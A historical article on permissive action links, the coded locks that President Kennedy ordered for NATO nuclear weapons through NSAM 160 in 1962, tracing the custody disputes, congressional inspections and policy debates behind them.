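# Permissive Action Links and NSAM 160: coded locks as a means of civilian control over weapons

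## Custody, authority and locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm until someone enters the right code, and the people who guard or carry it need not have that code. President John F. Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO in June 1962, through National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160). By then the armed forces held every weapon stationed with military units, so civilians could no longer keep control just by holding the weapons, and locks gave them another way to try to keep it. Similar locks might also restrain autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. How well this would work depends a good deal on what the nuclear locks achieved.

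### Possession, permission and the means to fire

Three questions about a nuclear weapon are easy to confuse: who has it, who may order its use, and what would stop it from working without that order.

*Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, defines custody as responsibility for controlling the movement and transfer of a weapon and access to it. Custody does not include permission to use the weapon. Under the department's directive *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013, amended in 2022), only the president may order the use of American nuclear weapons. The directive defines "use control" as all the design features, procedures, security and safety rules that allow authorized use and "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. Its glossary defines "prevent" as making an event less likely, with no absolute assurance that it will not happen, although another entry refers to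 "absolute control" of the weapons at all times.

Custody, authority and control of the locks can belong to different people. In January 1969 National Guard soldiers, who belong to the states, crewed more than half of the active air defence units in the continental United States, including batteries of nuclear-armed Nike Hercules missiles. They took operational orders from the North American Air Defense Command. But they could not have custody of the warheads because they were not employees of the Department of Defense, and a federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warheads. The Pentagon's internal *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), 1978) describes this arrangement.

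NATO divided control in a similar way. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), NATO commanders send the mission order to the allied unit that will deliver the weapon, while American commanders separately send release authority to the American unit guarding it. The guards hand over the weapon only after a valid order has arrived by both routes.

### How the armed forces gained custody

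The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and made it responsible for developing, manufacturing and keeping atomic weapons. Supporters of the Act expected scientists to cooperate more readily with civilians than with the military. They also argued on constitutional grounds that civilians who answered directly to the president should control such powerful weapons. The Act let the president transfer weapons to the military when he saw fit.

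The armed services wanted immediate custody of atomic weapons. General Kenneth Nichols drafted their case in 1948, appealing to unity of command. He argued that a function under "two masters" leaves room for failure, and that soldiers cannot rely on a weapon they have never handled. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to look after. President Harry Truman refused the transfer in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, and called custody of atomic weapons "the proper function of the civil authorities".

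He then gave it up in pieces. The bombs of the time came in two parts, a non-nuclear assembly and a removable capsule of nuclear material, and Truman could send the assembly abroad while civilians kept the capsule at home. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) records these main steps under Truman and his successor, Dwight Eisenhower:

| Date | What the armed forces received | What the AEC kept |
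| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1950 | Non-nuclear assemblies for Britain, Guam and an aircraft carrier | All the nuclear capsules, in the United States |
| June 1951 | Nuclear components for a small number of weapons, on Guam | The other capsules |
| June 1953 | Capsules to match assemblies already deployed, where no foreign government had a say | The rest of the nuclear stockpile |
| August 1955 | Dispersed weapons (those placed with military units) of up to 600 kilotons | Dispersed weapons above 600 kilotons, on military bases and ships |
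| February 1959 | All dispersed weapons | A reserve in storage sites |

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the 1946 Act, hardly changed the legal basis for custody of nuclear weapons. Congress again left it to the president to direct transfers "from time to time", and presidents used that authority to move weapons into military custody.

The arrangement of 1955 was the last serious attempt to control the largest weapons through civilian possession. An AEC custodian lived alongside the bombers, and nobody could insert a capsule without the custodian's express approval and presence. In April 1956, however, Eisenhower approved an automatic transfer of all finished weapons if a senior commander declared a defence emergency, with no further presidential decision. From February 1957 military officers stood in for the civilian custodians at all dispersed locations.

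The president kept legal authority over the use of nuclear weapons as custody passed to the military, though Eisenhower granted some of it in advance to air defence commanders in 1956. But civilians lost a physical means of control. While the AEC held the capsules, someone outside the military chain of command had to hand one over before a bomb could work. By 1959 that was no longer true of any dispersed weapon, and newer designs had no separate capsule to withhold because the nuclear material was built in.

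The AEC's earlier custody of the weapons was limited in practice. At one permanent storage site around 1950, eleven AEC employees worked beside roughly 500 military personnel, who did most of the inspection, maintenance and guarding. By 1951, at least one member of the AEC thought its custody was "an empty concept". The weapons also remained under some civilian control after they passed to the military, since the secretary of defense is a civilian by law. But the secretary controls weapons by giving orders, which work only if people obey them.

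### Iklé's study and the two-person rule

Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, a research organization that then served the Air Force, considered the possibility that someone would disobey orders in a memorandum on accidental and unauthorized detonation. He finished it on 15 October 1958, a few months before the last dispersed weapons were transferred. Wellerstein and Kelly (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, report that it proposed "locks" on the weapons themselves and wider use of environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from firing until it has gone through the conditions of a real flight. They describe the sensors as a way for the warhead to detect that someone has formally authorized its use. This seems too generous, because a missile accelerates in the same way whether or not the president has ordered the launch. A sensor therefore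 helps against a dropped bomb or a bomb set off on the ground, but hardly at all against a crew that fires without orders, a case that only the lock addresses.

In a passage that the blog Isegoria reposted as *Nuclear Explosion*, Iklé recalled that American nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that sometimes a single airman might have had access to a weapon and could have set it off alone. This is a second-hand recollection from long afterwards, so it deserves some caution.

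The two-person rule is a procedural safeguard against an airman acting alone. At least two people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense requires both to have passed a reliability screening and to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Engineers can also build the rule into equipment. On the Titan II missile, two people had to turn two keys at the same moment, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein 2018, *Two-man rule*). The Pentagon also bars people from serving on a two-person team that could reach a weapon if they have access to the Department of Energy's secret files on how to bypass the weapons' protections.

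Under the two-person rule, both people belong to the same unit and may share the same fears. If they agree to act, the rule does not stop them. With a coded lock, they also need a code from a third party, who may be thousands of miles away.

### What counts as a PAL

The US government defines a permissive action link (PAL) as a device "included in or attached to a nuclear weapon system" that blocks arming or launching until someone enters "a prescribed discrete code or combination". The device may include cables and other equipment outside the weapon. The number that unlocks it is called the enabling code.

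The words "or launching" make this definition broad enough to include controls on the missile or aircraft, but writers on the subject often use a narrower one. The computer security researcher Steven Bellovin argued for the narrower definition in *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004), a post to a cryptography mailing list. He wrote that a PAL is part of the weapon and sits inside its tamper-resistant barrier, while a different system governs the launch vehicle. He calls that system a "use control system", which is confusing because in official language "use control" covers all of these controls. "Launch lock" is a clearer name for a coded control on the missile, aircraft or launch centre. The 1996 Department of Defense manual makes much the same distinction. It lists PALs among the features of the warhead, and separately lists a Positive Enable System, which requires a code before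 an intercontinental missile can launch, and a Code Enable System for bombs and for cruise missiles on bombers and submarines.

The difference between a launch lock and a PAL matters most when someone takes the weapon. A thief who unbolts a warhead from its missile leaves the launch lock behind, but if the warhead has a PAL, that lock goes with it.

Safety devices are meant to prevent accidental detonation, not unauthorized use. American designers must keep the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions, before the enabling and arming signals arrive, to no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, and to one in a million in a credible accident such as a crash or a fire. They use barriers against lightning and other stray electricity, switches that respond only to a signal pattern unlike anything in nature, and components that fail early in a fire and leave the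 weapon inoperable. Bellovin points out that the signals from the environmental sensors originate outside the tamper-resistant barrier, so a capable person could presumably fake them.

The last of these is the authorization order, the authenticated message in which the president or another competent authority orders the use of nuclear weapons. It may or may not include the enabling code. A crew can confirm that the order is genuine by checking a code in the message against one in a sealed envelope, but this authentication code does not unlock anything. If neither the weapon nor the launcher has a lock, the crew could fire without receiving the order.

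### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one requirement can undermine the other. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Feaver (2017) describes the danger on the "always" side as a force that would "fail impotent, rather than merely fail safe". An enemy who thinks he can cause such a failure has a reason to strike first.

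The restrictions on the AEC's capsules hindered obedient crews as well as reckless ones. In April 1956 Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson complained that air crews could not load the capsule for a large bomb until the president had released it. If they had to flee a threatened base before then, they would take off with an incomplete weapon and have to land again before they could attack.

A permissive action link (PAL) lets the crew carry the whole weapon, so they don't need an extra landing to collect a missing part. But if an attack cuts them off from whoever holds the code, they can't use the weapon even if they have a valid reason to. Planners can guard against this by storing the code near the weapon, but a thief or a desperate officer may then find it.

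Feaver doubts that hardware alone can ensure civilian control. In his testimony he ranked it below "software", meaning rules such as who holds the PAL codes and who may send them out, and ranked both below "wetware", the people. He also described a "paradox of control". The more tightly senior leaders restrict their subordinates, even to the point of preventing them from doing their jobs, the more reason the subordinates have to find workarounds that the leaders may never learn of.

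The phrase "always/never" leaves out a third demand. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers (2017) describe a trilemma, in which political leaders also want much stricter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones. This is a separate requirement, because a code in a general's safe would stop thieves and sergeants but leave the president depending on the general.

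### Assertive and delegative control

In *Guarding the Guardians*, a history of nuclear custody, Feaver (1992) describes the choice civilians face between assertive control, in which they keep the means of using nuclear weapons in their own hands, and delegative control, in which they trust the military with the weapons.

Later scholars have framed this as a question of what happens when the people holding the weapons lose contact with the leadership. In a paper on newer nuclear powers, also published by the Nautilus Institute as *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), the political scientist Vipin Narang calls a system assertive if the weapons fail safe without orders from above, and delegative if they "fail deadly" because whoever has them can use them. Narang (2020) admits to a "long-standing uneasiness" with this pair of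 terms, though he had used it in his own book. He prefers to ask when leaders remove the controls and let the holders of the weapons use them. That seems right, since a single label doesn't show whether a government that keeps tight control in peacetime would give it up early in a crisis.

In Feaver's chapter titles, American assertive control begins in 1945–1947, is breached in 1950–1952, gives way to delegative control by 1953–1958 and has a "resurgence" in 1959–1962. Eisenhower gave the armed forces all the remaining dispersed weapons in 1959, so the resurgence did not come from civilians regaining possession. Coded locks fit the dates much better. Feaver and Geers write that a PAL lets a government separate "possession from usability", because soldiers can keep the weapon while someone else keeps the code. Feaver credits members of Congress with pressing for the locks. Their interest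 grew in 1960, when a group of them toured NATO bases to see what American custody meant in practice.

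## American bombs on allied aircraft, 1959–1961

The bases they toured belonged to a programme only three years old. In December 1957, after the Soviet Union launched its first Sputniks, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles offered NATO a stockpile of American nuclear warheads in Europe. Allied troops would fly the aircraft and operate the missiles, while American troops would keep custody of the warheads and release them if war came. The allies had fallen short of their goals for conventional forces. Since 1956, NATO's strategy had relied on tactical nuclear weapons from the start of a war, so the warheads had to be close to the units that would use them.

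Custody in this programme required the United States to control access to a weapon so closely that "it would take an act of force" to obtain it without permission. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) points out in its 1978 history that nobody specified how much force. The host country protected the weapons against enemy troops and saboteurs, so the Americans depended for much of their security on the allies whose access they had to control.

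### What the American custodians held back

With many weapons, a custodian could keep a part without which the warhead would not explode. How much he kept depended on how quickly the weapon had to be ready. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) describes these arrangements around 1960:

| Weapon | When the warhead joined its carrier | What the custodian kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
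| Honest John, Corporal and Lacrosse missiles, 8-inch howitzer | In an advanced alert, on an American commander's authority | The nuclear capsule or the arming plug |
| Nike Hercules air defence missile | At all times, for some missiles | The arming plug, the motor igniters and control of the firing console |
| Thor and Jupiter ballistic missiles | In peacetime | Control of the launch, but no part of the warhead |
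| F-84F and F-100 strike aircraft on alert | In peacetime, for two aircraft per squadron | Apparently no part; he had to keep the bomb "under his control" |

The aircraft were on quick reaction alert, ready to take off within fifteen minutes. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, ordered this alert in January 1960, and the procedures took effect in July. He allowed it only for allies he thought capable, and he could put bombs on more aircraft when tension rose. The pilots had no permission to fly with the bombs until he released them.

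The Department of Defense generally required the custodian to remove at least one essential component and store it separately, except where this would be a "gross violation of the principle of military readiness". The exception covered the weapons that could be launched soonest, so the custodian had the least control over the weapons that gave him the least time to react. If an allied pilot started his engine without orders, the American beside the aircraft could only try to stop him by force.

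### Agnew's sentry

Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw such a guard when he visited a NATO base with members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional panel that oversaw nuclear matters. His account reached a wide audience in 2024, when Time published an excerpt from a book by the journalist Annie Jacobsen. She drew on a paper by Agnew and his Los Alamos colleague Glen McDuff that the laboratory had recently declassified.

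Agnew recalled four F-84F fighter-bombers at the end of a runway, each carrying two Mark 7 bombs. One "very young U.S. Army private," surrounded by foreign troops, guarded them with a rifle and eight rounds of ammunition. When Agnew got home, he asked Don Cotter, an engineer at Sandia Laboratories, whether an electronic lock could go into the bomb's firing circuit.

In another version of the story, the base is in Germany or Turkey, the pilot is already in the cockpit, and the guard is an eighteen-year-old with a carbine. The visitors ask the guard what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off. He replies that he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb instead. The people who tell this version concede that the details are hazy.

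Both versions seem to depend on Agnew's memory. Long before the Los Alamos paper came out, he discussed the lock's development with Cotter and the military's opposition to it in *Interview with Harold M. Agnew* (Palevsky, 2005). The date in Jacobsen's account, December 1959, does not fit well with other events. Norstad did not order the alert until January 1960, and the committee's big inspection tour took place in November and December 1960. Agnew could have made an earlier trip, but it seems more likely that the date is a year too early.

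In the same paper, Agnew also wrongly claimed that his lock was the reason the president acquired the "football", the satchel of emergency papers that a military aide carries. According to the Arms Control Association's *Presidents and the ‘Nuclear Football’*, photographs show naval aides with a locked satchel by 1957, and the idea came from a White House aide, Edward Beach.

So it would be unwise to rely on the eight rounds or the exchange about shooting the bomb. The general picture is much better supported. Norstad's rules allowed complete bombs on allied aircraft if an American custodian watched them, and the members of Congress who inspected the bases complained about American forces' "limited possession" of weapons on alert.

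### Who possessed the bombs?

Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 barred anyone, including a foreign government, from possessing an American atomic weapon. The word "custody" does not appear in the Act. Dulles seems to have introduced it with his 1957 offer, and the Joint Committee objected when the Department of Defense replaced "possession" with "custody" and based looser procedures on it.

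The committee had a particular grievance about this because Congress had widened the scope for nuclear cooperation with allies in 1958, after officials testified that the nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles. Within two years, the components were with the aircraft on the runway.

The first serious quarrel was over the Genie, a nuclear air-to-air rocket that the Eisenhower administration wanted to put on British Lightning interceptors. If an attack seemed imminent, the aircraft could take off with the rockets before anyone had fired a shot. Chet Holifield, a California congressman and the committee's acting chairman, objected at a hearing on 2 February 1960. He accepted that a guarded rocket on a parked aircraft was almost as secure as one in a storage bunker. But "after the wheels are up", he said, the United States no longer possessed it, and the president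 had no constitutional authority to give up possession in this way before hostilities began. The committee counted only actual fire or bombing against allied forces or territory as hostilities.

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the committee that year, thought that an American weapon on an allied aircraft was in joint possession even while the aircraft was on the ground, and that the law did not allow this. He proposed a bill to permit joint possession if Congress approved the arrangements.

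The State and Defense departments rejected both arguments. They held that the United States kept possession as long as taking the weapon would require force and break an international agreement. They also believed the president could let armed aircraft take off when an attack was imminent. In December 1960 the State Department opposed any bill on joint possession because it would limit American freedom of action. The Genie plan had already lapsed that summer when its funding ran out.

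Anderson's position seems the strongest of these. The executive branch had considered how hard the weapon would be to steal instead of who held it. That is a sensible way to judge security, and armies usually protect valuable things with guards who have orders to shoot. But Congress had written a rule about possession, and it is hard to see how a pilot sitting in an aircraft carrying a bomb had no share in possessing it. Holifield's view that possession changed at take-off was easier to apply, but by then it was too late for the guard to act.

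### The inspection of late 1960

Holifield led the subcommittee that went to see the weapons. Senator Wallace Bennett and Representatives Craig Hosmer, Wayne Aspinall and Jack Westland went with him, as did John Graham of the AEC. They visited more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Consultants from Los Alamos and Livermore, the two weapons design laboratories, helped prepare the report and went through it word by word.

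Holifield sent the summary to President Kennedy on 15 February 1961, less than four weeks after the inauguration. Kennedy had asked Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, to review NATO policy, and Holifield did not want to wait until the full committee had organized for the new Congress. His covering letter, which had the unanimous backing of the five members, warned of unauthorized use and accidental detonation under the "fictional" custody system (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961).

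He meant that the United States officially had sole possession of the weapons but in practice shared it. American guards were present, but an allied unit had the aircraft, the trained crew and the complete bomb, and probably far more soldiers on the base. Some people inside the government agreed, and thought that allied forces could easily take the weapons if they felt they needed them and that the United States had no effective plan to prevent it.

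The subcommittee was also angry that nobody had told the Joint Committee about Norstad's alert order when he gave it, although the law required the Department of Defense to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) quotes the subcommittee's complaint that the executive branch had made numerous secret arrangements with allies outside the procedure that Congress had set up. Congress could block a formal agreement for cooperation within sixty days, but it had no such power over technical arrangements between the American air force and an allied one, which contained much of the detail.

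The members recommended at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, American vehicles to evacuate warheads in an emergency, and an independent American means of destroying them. They asked for training manuals in the crews' languages. They also proposed new means of arming and disarming weapons to protect against unauthorized use. The Pentagon's history describes this proposal as a PAL on all weapons in NATO Europe, using a term that came later.

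### Italy and Turkey

The members were especially worried about the Jupiter missiles, which were in fixed positions on land. Holifield had visited an Italian base that he thought highly vulnerable. He also feared a coup in Italy and believed there were too few American custodians. On 6 January 1961 he asked the outgoing administration not to send Congress a nuclear cooperation agreement with Italy until the committee had reconsidered NATO's whole nuclear position. Eisenhower sent it anyway on 17 January, three days before he left office.

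The United States planned five sites in Turkey for fifteen Jupiters. The subcommittee opposed them because Turkey was politically unstable and the sites were vulnerable, and suggested assigning the submarine-launched Polaris missile to NATO instead. The plan went ahead, and controlling the Turkish Jupiters became a problem during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

State Department officials noticed an underlying assumption that only Britain could be trusted with reliable land-based weapons. More sentries would not help much if the government changed, because guards who expected to deal with one disobedient pilot could find the base surrounded by the new regime's army. A coded lock could hinder both the pilot and the new government.

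### Six ways to arrange custody

The subcommittee set out six possibilities for the executive branch to consider:

1. The United States could take complete possession and custody of the weapons.
2. It could go back to keeping the warhead or nuclear component apart from its carrier, as Congress had expected in 1958.
3. It could continue with the "fictional" arrangements.
4. It could openly share possession on alert, through multinational NATO task forces.
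5. It could transfer the weapons, or control of them, to an independent NATO force.
6. It could transfer them to individual NATO countries, on different terms for different countries.

None of these options mentions a lock, which appears in the report among the operational problems, alongside evacuation and training. The omission is understandable, because a lock could make the third option much safer without making it clearly legal. Section 92 did not distinguish between usable and unusable bombs.

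The second option was the most familiar, and it would have restored the assurance that officials gave in 1958. But it lengthened the time needed to ready an aircraft, and it had a security problem that Agnew described in 2005 while discussing Pakistan. A Pakistani brigadier had told him that his country kept its warheads separate from its missiles, and Agnew thought this was bad because "some guy in a pickup truck" could drive off with a warhead. In the same interview, for the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, he admitted that people with enough access and time could get round any protective device. The device was valuable because a thief could not simply grab the weapon and use it.

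### The case for the existing arrangements

State Department officials were sceptical of the tour. They thought many of the members had hoped to find examples that supported their existing beliefs about loose custody, and had found them. There was some truth in this. Holifield had been warning Congress about military pressure on civilian control since 1954, and in February 1960, months before the trip, he told the House that civilian control had undergone "erosion". But the bombs were on the runway, and the executive branch's own description of the alert agreed with his on the main facts.

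The officials had a better point about the committee's aims, which were hard to reconcile. The subcommittee wanted stronger safeguards against unauthorized use. It also worried that NATO units at the border might be overrun while they waited for Norstad's permission to fire, and it proposed a second, separate communications network in case political indecision delayed an order. The wider committee was uneasy both about nuclear weapons spreading to more countries and about allies preventing the United States from using weapons when it wanted to.

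The Department of Defense maintained that allied forces should be able to keep essentially the same readiness as American ones, since otherwise there was little purpose in giving them nuclear missions. It said that removing a vital part from the ballistic missiles would cause too much delay and might even make the system less safe. Norstad and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had put several arrangements into effect without the secretary of defense's specific approval, on the grounds that the arrangements followed agreed policy and custody principles. The Chiefs also resisted Acheson's proposals in 1961, replying that NATO strategy as Norstad interpreted it was already flexible enough.

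The claim that the safeguards were adequate is hard to judge because outsiders had so little chance to test it. Even the State Department could not get a proposed inspection of the stockpile sites approved, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*. Department officials then hoped to persuade Norstad, during a visit he was to make to Washington, that the department needed to know about custody. No ally is known to have seized a bomb from an alert aircraft in these years, but that is little evidence of what would have happened in a coup or a war scare.

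### Kennedy stops the dispersal

Four days before leaving office, Eisenhower approved another round of dispersal. The AEC's acting chairman, Graham, who had been on the tour with Holifield, was the first to hold up the weapons. On 7 February 1961 he told Kennedy that the AEC would delay the dispersal so that the new president could review it. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), the AEC did this because it doubted the wisdom of sending more weapons abroad, especially to Western Europe, and because it believed that moving weapons from its own storage sites to military ones was eroding civilian control.

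Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, accepted only part of this. In April he advised Kennedy to send no more weapons for allied forces until the NATO review was complete, but to resume deliveries to American forces, who needed warheads for their new missiles. He did not agree that transferring weapons to the Department of Defense weakened civilian control. Kennedy followed his advice on 20 May, so American units, which also held complete weapons, went on receiving more. The halt on weapons for allies did not remove those already in Europe. By Gilpatric's later count, about 500 warheads had gone there under the NATO programme before it stopped.

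Kennedy also ordered work on the security of the weapons already in Europe. The index *National Security Action Memorandum* lists three presidential memoranda of 6 April 1961: NSAM 35 on the missiles for Turkey, NSAM 36 on "improving the security of nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorized use", and NSAM 37 on Norstad's procedures for ordering nuclear use. Two weeks later Kennedy approved a policy directive based on Acheson's review, which had recommended securing the deployed weapons quickly and forbidding local commanders to use them, even in self-defence, without explicit authority from the president or his delegate.

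The Berlin crisis that summer made the matter more urgent. On 31 August the White House asked a task force under General Earle Partridge to look at stronger controls over the weapons in Europe. OpEdNews reports that Partridge found the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control and considered Norstad's deployments "appropriate to the situation", which gave the military's view some support. But he also recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces, the danger Holifield had described. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the task force had not really concentrated on weapons security and that the Pentagon should study it further.

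Kennedy also wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, kept the halt in place until plans for installing PALs were under way. The locks had to guard against both "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one", which a person of any nationality might make.

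## Kennedy's order of June 1962 (NSAM 160)

Kennedy lifted the halt in the spring of 1962, before the locks were ready. On 1 May Gilpatric and Bundy explained the decision to Holifield and other senior members of the Joint Committee. The minutes, *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), record a plan to send about 1,000 more warheads for allied forces by July: 125 for strike aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and 480 for air defence. These would roughly triple the number in Europe under the NATO programme.

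Kennedy's conditions were that the allies would get only the lower-yield types of two-stage (thermonuclear) weapon, that no aircraft on quick reaction alert would carry a two-stage weapon, and that Turkish strike aircraft would get no nuclear weapons for the time being. He also gave top priority to fitting locks, then called permissive links, to the Jupiter missiles and afterwards to other weapons. When Holifield asked, Gilpatric told him that the warheads would go out before the locks. Officials also wanted to avoid publicity about how custody worked on the alert aircraft until the locks had made American custody "more effective", which came close to conceding what Holifield had been telling them for more than a year.

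### The order and Wiesner's memorandum

The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), dated 6 June, is a four-paragraph order to the secretaries of state and defense, the chairman of the AEC and the budget director. Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons that NATO commands already had or were due to receive, for American and allied forces alike. The AEC would need a supplementary appropriation from Congress. The secretary of defense had to submit an installation schedule for Kennedy's approval, after consulting the secretary of state about the political problems of having some weapons assigned to American forces and others to allies. Kennedy also told the AEC to begin urgent research on more advanced locks.

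He set no deadline, did not specify who should hold the codes, and gave no reasons. For those, one has to turn to the memorandum he attached, which his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had written on 29 May after consulting the AEC and the Department of Defense. Wiesner listed four things a lock might be meant to do, in what he considered increasing order of technical difficulty:

1. Protect weapons from a single psychotic person.
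2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Keep American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during high tension or combat.
4. Make weapons useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized them by force.

Most items on this list can be ranked by how much time and skill the lock has to withstand. A disturbed airman may have only a few minutes alone with a bomb. A whole unit in wartime has tools, technicians and perhaps nobody to interrupt it, and a government that captures a bomb can send it to a laboratory. The legal requirement can't be ranked this way, and Wiesner left it out of his review.

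Wiesner based the programme on the best equipment available, what it could do, and how quickly the AEC could install it, rather than on any one of these aims. He judged that existing measures already gave some protection against the psychotic individual, and that the locks would make it "probably decisive". The locks would also "certainly deter" military units from using their weapons without authority. He may have written "deter" rather than "prevent" because a unit with enough time could have bypassed the locks of 1962. The locks could not fully protect a captured weapon. That would require a mechanism to destroy the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed one yet.

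John Pender, a State Department official, had already considered the legal question in July 1961, in a memorandum to the department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes. He thought a lock would prevent unauthorized use by friendly forces but would not stop anyone from seizing a weapon or getting access to it. It might therefore fail to settle the custody dispute with the Joint Committee, though it would probably remove the main motive for seizing a weapon. The effect on motive matters a good deal for security, because a government has less reason to surround an air base if it can't use the bombs inside.

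### Five programmes

For a crash programme, the AEC recommended electromechanical locks on most aircraft bombs and on the warheads of longer-range missiles. Some bombs would get simple combination locks as a stopgap. For those bombs and for short-range weapons such as the Honest John, custodians would keep the arming plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. The AEC had no specific hardware to offer for the Davy Crockett, a small infantry weapon that troops might carry close to the front.

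It also estimated how much five programmes would cost and when each could be finished. Wiesner presented them to Kennedy as the full range of choices:

| Alternative | Weapons to be locked | Total cost | Cost in fiscal year 1963 | Completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft normally on alert (four per squadron) | $2.9 million | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
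| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | $7.8 million | October 1963 |
| 3 | All weapons for allied forces, with no exception for Britain | $10.2 million | $8.7 million | December 1963 |
| 4 | All weapons for allied forces, and American weapons dispersed to NATO, except those on American delivery systems based in Britain | $15.2 million | $10.7 million | March 1964 |
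| 5 | All weapons for allied forces and all American weapons dispersed to NATO, including those in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | $10.7 million | August 1964 |

Wiesner considered these sums small. He told Kennedy that the technology and the cost left him free to decide purely on policy grounds.

Kennedy chose the largest programme, at $23.4 million. Locks for all the allied forces' weapons would have cost $10.2 million, so more than half of the money was for weapons in American hands. He had no legal reason for this extra spending, because American bombs on American aircraft did not raise the problem of foreign possession.

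At a hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Holifield said that members had been interested in the locking device since 1960, when they asked their consultants Harold Agnew and John Foster to look into it, and that they supported the president's decision to install it. But the committee thought that locks on weapons aboard American ships might cause delay and were unnecessary, since those weapons were entirely in American hands.

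Diplomacy probably explains part of Kennedy's choice. OpEdNews suggests that he may have rejected the smallest programme because it seemed unfair, since it would have locked only the Jupiters and the bombs carried by allied aircraft. On 1 May Bundy had argued that NATO forces with the same mission should have the same kinds of weapons, or the alliance might break up into separate national nuclear forces. Holifield rejected parity, partly because the Europeans had not provided the conventional forces they had promised. But locking American weapons too would at least spare Kennedy from telling the Germans or the Italians that he distrusted only them.

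The two largest programmes differed by $8.2 million, which paid for locks on weapons for American aircraft in Britain and on carriers at sea. Equal treatment is a less convincing reason for this extra spending, because locks there would have done little to reassure the allies. Perhaps Kennedy wanted a simple rule with no exceptions. The larger programme also cost no more than the smaller one in its first year.

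Whatever his reasons, this choice gave the lock a second purpose. The dispute of 1960 and 1961 was mostly about whether foreigners could get at American weapons. Under Kennedy's order, an American unit in Germany would also need a code before it could use its own weapons. Whether this gave civilians more control over the armed forces depended on who had the code.

### Where to keep the number

Wiesner wrote that the numbers that opened the locks "could be held at any echelon of command". If necessary, the American custodial officer could have them, and the weapons would then be as ready for use as they were without locks. Wiesner repeated this later in the memorandum and acknowledged that giving the officer the numbers would also return control to its existing level.

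How much control civilians had therefore depended on who held the code. If the custodian at the airfield held it, an allied pilot who took off without orders would have a bomb he couldn't readily arm, so the lock would be a much better safeguard than a sentry with a rifle. But it would not restrain the custodian, or an American commander who persuaded him to open it. If Norstad's headquarters held the code, the lock would restrain the local commander but not Norstad. To restrain him as well, the president would have to keep the code outside Norstad's command.

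Wiesner called this "a communication and management problem". It could be simple or very complex, depending on the level of command, the coding procedures and whether different weapons had different numbers. If all weapons shared one number, a headquarters would have less to send, but it could not release one bomb without revealing the number for the rest. Separate numbers would avoid this but require more messages during a war.

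He thought that, in the simplest case, a headquarters that could transmit an order to fire could also transmit the number. He added that any control at all presumably required some such link. This is a good answer to the complaint that locks cause delay, except for a unit that has lost contact with its headquarters or has permission to fire without asking.

In the order, Kennedy required locks on American and allied weapons but postponed deciding who would hold the codes. A president could therefore keep every lock in place and still give up most of his control by passing the codes down to the units.

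### The Joint Chiefs' objections

The services and the Joint Chiefs had opposed Agnew's idea for the locks from the start, as had Norstad and General Thomas Power, who ran the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range nuclear force. The Chiefs argued that no single device could be expected to improve both safety and readiness. They considered the weapons in Europe safe enough, given what commanders needed to do with them.

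The Chiefs' other concern was the chain of command. In 1961 Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, proposed "interlocks" for nuclear weapons, and the Chiefs wrote their own paper on custody. According to OpEdNews, they found the existing arrangements satisfactory and distrusted anything that might let someone circumvent the established command. Stern seems to have thought that his device would not affect the normal channel for orders. Both views are reasonable, because a lock need not change who gives orders, but it lets whoever keeps the code stop a commander's order from taking effect.

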